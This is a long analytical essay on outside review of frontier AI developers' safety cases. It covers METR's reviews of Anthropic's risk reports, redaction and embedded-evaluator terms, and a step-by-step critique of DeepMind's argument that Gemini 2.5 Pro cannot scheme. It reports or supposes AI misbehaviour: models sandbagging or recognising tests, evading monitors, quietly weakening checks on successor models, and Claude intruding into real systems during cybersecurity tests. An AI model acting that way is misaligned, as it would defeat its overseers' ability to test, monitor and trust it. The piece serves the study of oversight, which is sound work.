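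The second reason has some merit. If METR had found a technique that doubled the pace of research, publishing it could easily have made other companies faster too. But the same reasoning would justify hiding almost any explanation of why AI is speeding up, and it applies most strongly when the evidence is most alarming. It also justifies keeping the evidence only from competitors, not from a regulator or a second reviewer bound to secrecy. thezvi accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

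McCandlish's first reason protects the company, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were made for that reason alone. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares that month, so a lot of information could have counted as commercially sensitive.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in September that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. If only one group has seen the evidence, other researchers can't find its mistakes or learn from its methods. They can't do either for most of what METR considered important in the November assessment, even though METR did nearly everything its agreement allowed to make the gaps visible.

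### Embedded evaluators have started work

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. It also encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. McCandlish described the acceleration assessment as separate from this arrangement. As of 5 November, METR's list of publications included no report from the embedded team.

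Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator, which NDTV describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| **Second** | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object in public | None named |
| **Third** | Much like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

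The embedded team has better terms than METR had in November. Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or practices, and can remove only narrowly defined kinds of information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture as examples. If the full list is not much longer, these terms would have ruled out many of Anthropic's November redactions. The embedded team's first report will show how narrow the categories are in practice.

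Because privileged material is excluded, a company that asks its lawyers to investigate an incident may be able to withhold much of the record from an evaluator. The agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the company to hand over the facts of every incident, even if the lawyers' advice stays private.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR's team resembles those inspectors more in its access than in its authority. Bank inspectors work for a regulator and the bank can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and the published terms don't oblige it to keep the team.

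OpenAI has promised something similar. METR has reported two short placements there, the six-day investigation and a three-week project in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, although one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. The right to publish is the first thing to compare in future announcements, since a company can easily provide a desk and a laptop without giving up much control.

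### A procedure for settling redactions

METR's agreements contain many of the parts of a good redaction procedure, but none of them includes a neutral person who can settle a dispute. A fuller procedure could work like this:

1. Before the review starts, both sides agree on a closed list of grounds for redaction, such as customers' data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. "Any non-public information" is too broad to limit anything.
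2. The reviewer finishes the report, including its conclusions, and sends it to the developer. The developer has ten working days to mark what it wants to remove.
3. The developer enters each redaction in a log, with the kind of information, the ground for removing it and the harm it expects from publication.
4. The reviewer records whether she accepts the reason and whether the passage matters to her conclusion.
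5. The two sides look for a substitute, such as a range instead of an exact figure, or a later publication date.
6. If they still disagree, someone whom both sides accepted at the start reads the full text and decides within another ten working days. If there is no decision by then, the report comes out with the passage removed and the reviewer's objection in its place.
7. The reviewer publishes the log with the report. The developer's board gets the full version, and so does a regulator where the law allows it.

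For an imaginary developer, part of the log might look like this:

| Withheld | Ground | Effect on the conclusion | What readers get instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of two customers | Customer data | None | "Two hospitals" |
| Monthly training compute | Trade secret | Supports it | "Grew no faster than last year" |
| An unreleased model's test score | Trade secret, which the reviewer disputes | Depends on it | A range now, and the exact score after release |

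A log can be very short, and readers should get it without having to ask. When readers asked what was missing from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed three things: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions.

The log must also cover evidence that the developer withholds without a visible redaction. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the procedure by paraphrasing its evidence instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on in the February 2026 risk report. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details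 was appropriate.

The fourth step requires two separate judgements, as do the redaction questions in Anthropic's policy. A reviewer may agree that a passage is dangerous to publish and still tell readers that her conclusion depends on it.

A developer can also check its own redactions before an outsider does. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft August risk report omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the check took 24 minutes. That is quick enough to do every time, but a company's own model shouldn't make the final decision about what the company may withhold.

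The hardest part is finding someone to settle disputes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can already rule that a report is significantly redacted, but its trustees may lack the technical knowledge to judge individual passages, and they are part of the company's governance. Where a suitable regulator exists, its staff would be better placed to settle disputes. Elsewhere, a retired researcher with no shares in any developer could do the job with a lawyer's help.

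### The reviewer's own security

Developers have some reason to be careful about granting deep access, because it makes a reviewer a more attractive target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026 and described them in detail that August.

In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal server. An app on it, written largely by AI, had a fault that silently switched off the login check. An attacker stole METR's key to public models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that METR lost no money, because the developer had supplied the credits free. But because nobody was paying, the key had no spending limit, which METR (2026) said was partly why it noticed the theft so late. METR was also used to heavy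 traffic and odd error messages from its ordinary work.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Over the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying its data. A bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished results, including some sensitive ones that should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher found the bug and told METR, which took the tool down and paid a reward. METR believes that the attackers never discovered the bug and that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

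METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a head of security and put spending alerts on keys where it can. It had already been restricting each unreleased model's outputs to the people evaluating it and referring to the model by an animal codename. These measures are sensible, and METR deserves credit for publishing two near misses that it could probably have kept private. The incidents also show that a reviewer's weakest point may be a side project by someone who doesn't handle secrets.

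A reviewer can also endanger outsiders without leaking anything. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its account, quoted in Willison (2026), the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the connection open. Anthropic found three such incidents among 141,006 test runs. It then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new requirements for the organisations involved, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Before any such test, the developer and the evaluator should both check the network connection themselves instead of relying on the model's instructions.

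Secrecy also has a downside for the public. METR tells staff to base their comments about developers only on public information, except in official communications. The rule prevents leaks, but it may also prevent the people who know most about a company from correcting a misleading claim about it. An agreement should let a reviewer state publicly that a company's claim conflicts with evidence she has seen, even if she can't reveal the evidence.

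When a reviewer works on the developer's computers, secrets can leak from fewer places, but the developer may also be able to watch which files she opens and read her criticism as she drafts it. The reviewer should therefore keep her drafts on a system the developer can't read, and the agreement should restrict who can see the access logs and for what purpose.

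## Carrying out a review, step by step

Once reviewers have access, they need a procedure for judging whether the developer's argument holds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail and tries it on a real example. The review relied almost entirely on public documents, so others can check its findings.

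The example comes from Google DeepMind. In May 2025 its researchers published a safety case arguing that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, the ability to work out and use facts about its own situation.
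- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) developed for safety-critical engineering. Its central task is to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a step in an argument may fail. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural wish to show that it was safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the crash of a Nimrod aircraft as an example of what that wish can lead to. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the exercise was not an independent test of his method.

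Before any structured work, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. A client who can pay for only a week of review should therefore probably spend it on several independent readings. At the end, the team went back to the lists and found points that the structured work had missed. For example, the safety case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly capable of it.

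### 1. Fix the decision the case supports

A safety case that justifies releasing a model needs stronger evidence than does a research paper that tries out a method. The reviewers read DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still couldn't tell whether the paper was meant as a safety case or a trial of a method. Google had released the model before the paper came out, since Fortune (2025) was already reporting in April that it lacked a model card. But staff could have finished the analysis before they published it, so the dates don't show whether Google used it to justify the release.

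Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the argument for a new model and gives results from running the tests again. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. DeepMind called this part of its assessment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, and DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. The company therefore relied on the argument when it assessed the model for release.

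The reviewers did not cite that report, although it came out five months before theirs. A reviewer who can't get a clear answer about a safety case's purpose should look for places where the developer has since used it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels. A model that reaches the stealth and situational awareness level gets periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside the company. DeepMind requires a full safety case only at its higher, "critical" levels.

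### 2. Define the claim and the system

DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Read literally, this covers accidents as well as scheming, but the rest of the paper is mostly about scheming, and its abstract says only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing harm that way. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. If so, the claim depends on the quality of that oversight as well as on the model's limitations.

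The paper also didn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide the exact threshold. Barrett and colleagues couldn't test the claim without a threshold, so they defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance. A reviewer who has to supply a definition should show it to the developer early, since the verdict may depend on it.

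The definition of the system was just as unclear. DeepMind hadn't said whether "AI model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers drew a diagram with eleven components, including the people who assign and approve the model's work, and said that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. That criticism is a little harsh, because DeepMind ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer. But the tests did leave out memory that lasts between sessions and the company's actual arrangements for approving the model's work.

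Finally, a claim needs an expiry date. DeepMind's claim covered "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers pointed out that developers are trying to improve abilities such as planning and situational awareness, because they make products more useful. They therefore wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

### 3. List the routes to harm

Reviewers should make their own list of ways the system could cause harm before they read the developer's list, or they will tend to think of the same dangers. This team had already read DeepMind's paper, which names three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. Another team could give two members only a description of the system, and keep the safety case from them until they have finished their list.

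Even so, the reviewers found routes that DeepMind's argument doesn't cover. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to those that customers use. The agent changes a setting, the automated checks pass, and a colleague approves the change. Under ordinary traffic, the new setting causes an outage that hits hospitals and payment companies using Google's cloud. The agent would have to be able to write code, but it wouldn't have to be stealthy, situationally aware or misaligned.

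In another, slower route, a model helps write the tests and monitoring systems that will check its successors, and weakens them slightly. The harm comes months or years later, when a more capable model gets past them.

For each route, the reviewer should record what starts it, which safeguard ought to stop it and what abilities the model needs. If a route needs neither of the abilities that DeepMind tested for, low scores on those tests can't rule it out. The reviewers judged accidents like the outage moderately plausible without extra safeguards, but they had no data on how often such safeguards fail. DeepMind could fairly reply that an outage caused by a careless engineer has nothing to do with scheming, but it would then have to narrow its headline claim.

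### 4. Decide how much rigour the stakes demand

Barrett and colleagues borrowed three questions from the car industry:

- **How severe is the harm?** Very, because DeepMind's claim is about severe harm.
- **How many people or systems does it expose?** Potentially billions of users, if staff across Google use the model on products such as Search and Android.
- **Could anyone control it once it started?** This is uncertain, since scheming is covert by definition.

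They concluded that the safety case needed a high level of rigour. For a car or an aircraft, that would mean a formal analysis of hazards, numerical risk targets and several independent kinds of evidence. DeepMind had published an informal discussion of threats and a set of test results.

The reviewers lacked some of the information they needed to answer the last two questions. It was reasonable to assume the worse case, but a reviewer who does so should say which facts would lower the rating. For example, far fewer people would be exposed if only 50 researchers used the model and it couldn't change any live system. Reviewers should also settle the rating before they weigh the evidence, so that they don't adjust the standard to fit what they find.

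### 5. Check each inference

The next step is to draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and look for defeaters at every link. *Undercutting* defeaters show that the evidence is too weak or doesn't bear on the claim. *Rebutting* defeaters are evidence that the claim is false. Two reviewers each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already named.

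Several of these concern the argument's logic. If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. If either is enough on its own, it has to show that both are missing. The reviewers thought either might be enough. A model with no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its instructions, and a model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their controls. So they recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both. The coding agent in step 3 suggests that even this would leave some routes to severe harm open.

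The reviewers also looked for real events that contradicted the argument. DeepMind had claimed that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two counter-examples:

- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
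- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But both incidents were accidents. They refute the claim that a bad change can't get past ordinary controls, but they don't show that a saboteur could get one through whenever it wanted to.

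The reviewers mention a more relevant case only in an appendix. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, hid unauthorised trades that had cost the bank about €4.9 billion by January 2008. DeepMind could still argue that he was unusually good at hiding things.

Reviewers should check the citations too. DeepMind claimed an expert consensus that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm, and cited two sources. One of those sources also describes alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

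### 6. Weigh the evidence

Evidence supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a popular way to score this, where C is the claim, E is the evidence and P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) ÷ (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the evidence is worthless. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a test 95% of the time, and a model with stealth would fail it 20% of the time. A failure then scores (0.95 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 0.65 in favour of the claim that the model lacks stealth. But a stealthy model might *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose. If that raised its failure rate to 80%, a failure would score only about 0.09.

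These numbers are invented, and the reviewers found real ones too subjective to publish. They gave their judgements in words instead.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the situational awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow:** it doesn't reliably show the ability on these tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Broad:** it lacks the ability that would matter in real use | Weak | Weak |

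The broad claims did badly partly because the tests overlapped. In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to realise that it needed to edit a configuration file. In one, a setting limited how much the model could write, and the model had to find and change it to finish a longer task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

The reviewers found two of the stealth tests really informative, one on covering tracks and one on evading an automated monitor. They described two others less consistently, calling them weak evidence about stealth in one appendix and weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

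They also objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't sandbagging. That is hard to prove, so it is better to ask what checks the developer ran. For Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind ran automated checks and read transcripts of the tests. It found no sandbagging, though the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment. That doesn't settle the question for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a similar check on that model would have been a useful answer to the objection.

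The two reviewers who did this step said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". This seems to understate the step's value a little, because the contrast between the narrow and broad claims is one of the clearest results in their review. A team that is short of time could skip the scoring and just ask, for each test, whether a dangerous model might have produced the same result.

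### 7. Write a counter-case

A *counter-case* is a structured argument against the developer's conclusion. It is easier to write than a safety case because it needs only one strong defeater, while the developer has to address every defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, but warn that a completely separate argument may raise irrelevant objections.

The reviewers argued that DeepMind's tests couldn't show that the model lacked dangerous abilities, that DeepMind hadn't justified its reliance on human oversight, and that testing a product isn't enough without checks on the company that makes it. They were trying to show only that DeepMind hadn't ruled out severe harm, not that it would happen.

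The first two mostly develop defeaters from step 5, while the third adds others. Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next unless the company controls how it makes changes, and a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. A reviewer who only works through the developer's argument can easily miss problems like these, because the argument never mentions them. Teams with time for only one counter-case should write it about something the developer left out.

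### 8. State the remaining doubt

No safety case removes every doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is complete only when the developer has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a *residual doubt*. To accept a doubt responsibly, the developer should estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is tolerable.

DeepMind had named ten of the defeaters itself and said its safety case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks, but found neither an estimate nor an explanation. They therefore called the case incomplete and didn't say how confident anyone should be in its main claim.

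That verdict doesn't mean Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. A reviewer should say whether she thinks a claim is false or only unproven, and list the unresolved doubts that could change the decision identified in step 1.

### What it cost

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. That is roughly 78 working days, or about four person-months, for a single round of comments.

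Anthropic's policy allows 30 days for a compulsory review, or about 21 working days. Doing the same 78 person-days of work in that time would take about four full-time reviewers (78 ÷ 21 ≈ 3.7), not counting any exchange with the developer. Reviewing a full risk report might take longer, since DeepMind's paper covers only one kind of risk.

An experienced team might also be faster. Some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case, and the team spent time producing material that DeepMind could have supplied, such as the diagram of the system. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Whoever sets the deadline should allow for such delays and count the time only from when the developer has handed over a complete file.

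The appendices contain a long list of what that file should include. The most useful items are:

- the decision that the safety case supports, and the exact model and uses it covers
- a description of the whole system, including tools, memory, monitoring and the people who can stop it
- the developer's own analysis of hazards and routes to harm, kept sealed until the reviewers have written theirs
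- for each test, the instructions, tools, pass mark and reason for choosing that pass mark, along with any checks for sandbagging
- sample transcripts, including failures and near misses
- the parts of the argument that the developer considers weakest, and the evidence that would overturn its conclusion

The sealing is not on their list, but it follows from their advice to form a view first. They also recommend naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author of any safety case behind a release. This makes criticism less personal and puts responsibility on the organisation that makes the decision.

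### How far to trust this review

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. It clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. So they often couldn't tell whether DeepMind had failed to do something or just hadn't published it. METR could put questions to Anthropic in its reviews, which made it less likely to mistake unpublished work for work that hadn't been done.

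The reviewers also judged the paper by the standards of a decision to deploy a model, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was only a research paper, the lack of numerical risk targets is unsurprising, but the vague headline claim would still be a fault.

The strictness of the standard is harder to assess. The reviewers note that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion trials in a row without a failure. DeepMind ran most of its later Gemini 3 Pro tests 50 times each. A model that failed a task 50 times out of 50 might still succeed up to about 6% of the time.

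No frontier developer could meet such a standard with behavioural tests, and if every safety case fails, reviewers can't use the standard to tell a careful developer from a careless one. The reviewers would answer that testing is the wrong kind of evidence for stakes this high, and they may be right. But older industries are an imperfect model. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice.

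The most useful findings don't depend on the stricter standard. In any industry, someone making a claim about severe harm should define "severe harm" and shouldn't count nine versions of one test as nine tests.

### Writing a finding that can be answered

Even a correct finding can be hard to answer. In one of their 20 defeaters, the reviewers say that a pass mark may be too low because DeepMind set it arbitrarily. They don't suggest a better pass mark or say whether one would change the conclusion, so DeepMind could just reply "we disagree". The reviewers suggest fixes for 12 of the 20 defeaters, but they don't rate how serious each defeater is.

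In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording defeaters, based on 46 papers. They complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". The form records which claim the defeater affects, why it matters, what it assumes, how serious it is, where it applies and whether the problem is still open. It also keeps the replies, because a later reviewer can learn as much from a rejected objection as from an accepted one.

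The full form is too long for most reviews. A shorter version for the overlapping tests might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Number and status** | 7, open |
| **Claim affected** | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness |
| **Problem** | Nine of the eleven tests check whether the model realises that it must edit a configuration file |
| **Why it matters** | One weakness could explain all nine failures, so they are not nine separate pieces of evidence |
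| **Assumption** | The published descriptions of the tests are complete |
| **Scope** | Mainly uses where the model has long-term memory or sees internal documents; the stealth tests are unaffected |
| **Severity** | High if the stealth evidence is also too weak; otherwise moderate, because the argument needs only one ability to be missing |
| **What would settle it** | More varied tests, a narrower claim, or evidence that the nine failures had different causes |
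| **Developer's reply** | *(blank, with a date by which it is due)* |

DeepMind could accept this finding and add tests, accept it in part and narrow its claim, or reject it by showing from transcripts that the model failed for different reasons. Each would be a reasoned answer that the reviewer could check.

So far, little evidence supports these forms. Gohar and colleagues tried theirs on a drone and a molecular device, and left trials with other users to future work. They also warn that people can fill in cards for minor problems and leave out the serious ones. A reviewer should therefore put findings that could change the decision first and move small corrections to an appendix.

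Before sending a finding, the reviewer can ask a colleague to write the developer's best reply to it. If the colleague can't tell what a good reply would have to show, the finding needs rewriting.

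## How developers have answered when no answer was required

Nothing yet requires a developer to fill in the last row of a card like that one, but enough reviews are now public to show what developers do when responding is optional. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports make up most of the record, because METR usually explains what it told the company, when it did so and which criticisms it later dropped. The record also includes OpenAI's handling of outside advice on its gpt-oss models. Anthropic made nearly all its visible changes before METR published, and it appears not to have publicly answered most of the criticisms that remained in the published reviews.

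### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

METR began its first review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent it a draft of the pilot sabotage report. The report and the review came out together ten weeks later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Before publication, both sides revised their documents several times, and METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12. Some of the 12 were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11.

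Outsiders can trace two changes from start to finish, and both earn grade 5. In the first, Anthropic corrected its claim about training pressure on its models' written reasoning. In the second, Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR asked it to summarise what it had removed. Anthropic told readers in the final version that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in *effective compute*, the computing power needed to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It kept the estimate itself private, which METR thought appropriate.

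METR also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning. In announcing the report, Bowman and colleagues wrote that drafting it and having it reviewed, both by METR and internally, had supported changes to training meant to make that reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. So the company credits reviewers, at least in part, with changing how it trains its models as well as how it describes them.

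Three significant issues remained when METR published:

- A model might pursue hidden aims without ever writing them down in its reasoning.
- Models might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests more easily than the company allowed for.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

Bowman and colleagues gave a grade 3 reply, fairly candid for a pilot, that addressed the reviews as a whole. They largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they thought more time would have settled some disagreements. They published anyway because the subject was timely. An appendix notes some improvements they would like to make, but the announcement doesn't identify the concerns they reject.

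### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The next review went much faster. Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic had a revised report ready six days later, on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version, with a list of the differences, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

| Part of Anthropic's argument | Issues in the first version | Issues in the second version |
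|---|---|---|
| **Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals** | 1 significant, 3 minor | 3 minor |
| **Tests found no evidence of such goals** | 4 minor | 3 minor |
| **The model could not hide such goals from the tests** | 3 significant, 1 minor | 3 significant, 1 minor |
| **The model's abilities are too limited for ambitious harm** | 2 significant, 1 minor | 1 significant, 1 minor |
| **Safeguards inside the company** | 4 minor | 1 minor |
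| **Which other models the report covers** | 1 significant | 1 significant |
| **Particular routes to harm** | 1 significant, 2 minor | 1 significant |
| **Total** | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |

Anthropic resolved eight of the 23 issues in under a week. Most of the eight were gaps in the written argument. For example, METR first objected that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as the likely source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages could also produce them. After Anthropic revised the argument, METR dropped the objection and changed its verdict on the first claim in the table from "mostly agree" to "agree".

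On the claim in the third row, METR expected that models could tell when a test was artificial, in which case their good behaviour in it would prove little. To answer that, Anthropic would have had to measure how often Opus 4.6 noticed the tests and whether noticing changed its behaviour. Six days was too short for much of that work, so METR was still "uncertain" about the claim in its second review.

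Some of the points Anthropic left unresolved did not need experiments. In its second review, METR still wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion depends on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. Anthropic had included that condition in the 2025 report, so restoring it would have taken one sentence. Anthropic also kept the claim that none of 16 surveyed staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, although five had first answered differently.

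Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and METR recorded how some of the answers changed its views. For example, METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then shared more results from its automated scan of those tasks and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Its staff had looked over the unscanned tasks and found nothing more worrying in them. METR downgraded the concern to minor.

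Opus 4.6 had done well on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without anyone noticing. In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. The answer left METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Answering honestly can therefore lose a developer some credibility, which is one reason a developer might prefer not to answer.

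Readers know about these exchanges only because METR described them. METR relayed the substance of some, such as the one about the scan, which gives outsiders something close to a reasoned answer. For others, it wrote only that "some information" had changed its mind.

### The automated-research section, May 2026

METR's harshest review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), led to the smallest changes. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. They still agreed with the conclusion, based on evidence from outside the report.

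The main criticism concerned the same survey of 16 staff. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. The questionnaire was also labeled as a survey for ruling a danger level in or out, and its key table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

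METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. By 27 April it expected two changes in response:

- Anthropic would make clear that one of the 16 had never directly answered the key question.
- It would add the word "modest" to its description of the technical improvements that the survey had asked staff to imagine.

Those changes would remove one significant and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor ones. Among those left is the objection that AI could speed up research dramatically and dangerously without automating all of it. Anthropic couldn't have rerun a February survey in April, but it could have explained why it still trusted the result or promised a better questionnaire next time.

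The developer did answer one objection privately. In March, METR had worried that following up with the five dissenting staff might have pressured them. After reading summaries of the conversations, METR had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it still considered the practice a minor issue.

### Whether the promised revisions appeared

When METR published its March reviews, Anthropic had not yet updated the public report. METR (2026) expected the update to match the version of 3 March and promised another review if the published text differed in important ways. METR (2026) made the same promise in May. METR's list of publications shows no further review of either report up to 5 November, which is consistent with either a faithful revision or no revision.

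The eight cleared issues and the two wording changes therefore reach grade 5 only if Anthropic put the new text in its public reports. METR has made this fairly easy to check, because its appendices quote the passages it objected to. A reader can search the February risk report for the word "modest" and for the respondent who didn't answer. Anthropic could spare readers this search by keeping a dated list of changes at the front of each report.

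### Old findings in new reports

A developer can also respond to a criticism through changes in its next report, although outsiders will then find it harder to tell why it made them. This happened with three of METR's findings.

METR warned in October 2025 that models might recognise when they are being tested, and made this its main disagreement in March 2026. Anthropic at first played down the problem, then listed among the limitations in its August 2026 report that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". This acknowledged the problem but did not strengthen the evidence.

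The second finding concerned upper limits on what a model can do. METR asked for better limits in 2025, criticised the staff survey twice in spring 2026, and suggested in May that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on research and more efficient algorithms. In August Anthropic cited leading indicators of its pace of research. It may have been following METR's advice, or it may have run out of useful tests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the evaluations to distinguish between them.

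METR also recommended testing the monitoring systems meant to catch misbehaving models. On 26 March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitors and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had seen METR's draft recommendations a month earlier and may have agreed to the exercise because of them, but the two organisations could equally have planned it before then.

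Anthropic may deserve more credit for responding to earlier reviews than it can prove, because neither the introduction nor the misalignment chapter of the August report has a heading for replies to them. Readers have to match old criticisms to new passages themselves.

### Two sections of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence. METR reviewed the sections on both risks.

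The review of the misalignment section followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the company offered METR employee-level access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Anthropic's comments led METR to clarify some wording and improve a method, but not to change any conclusion. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic appears not to have replied publicly, which is grade 1.

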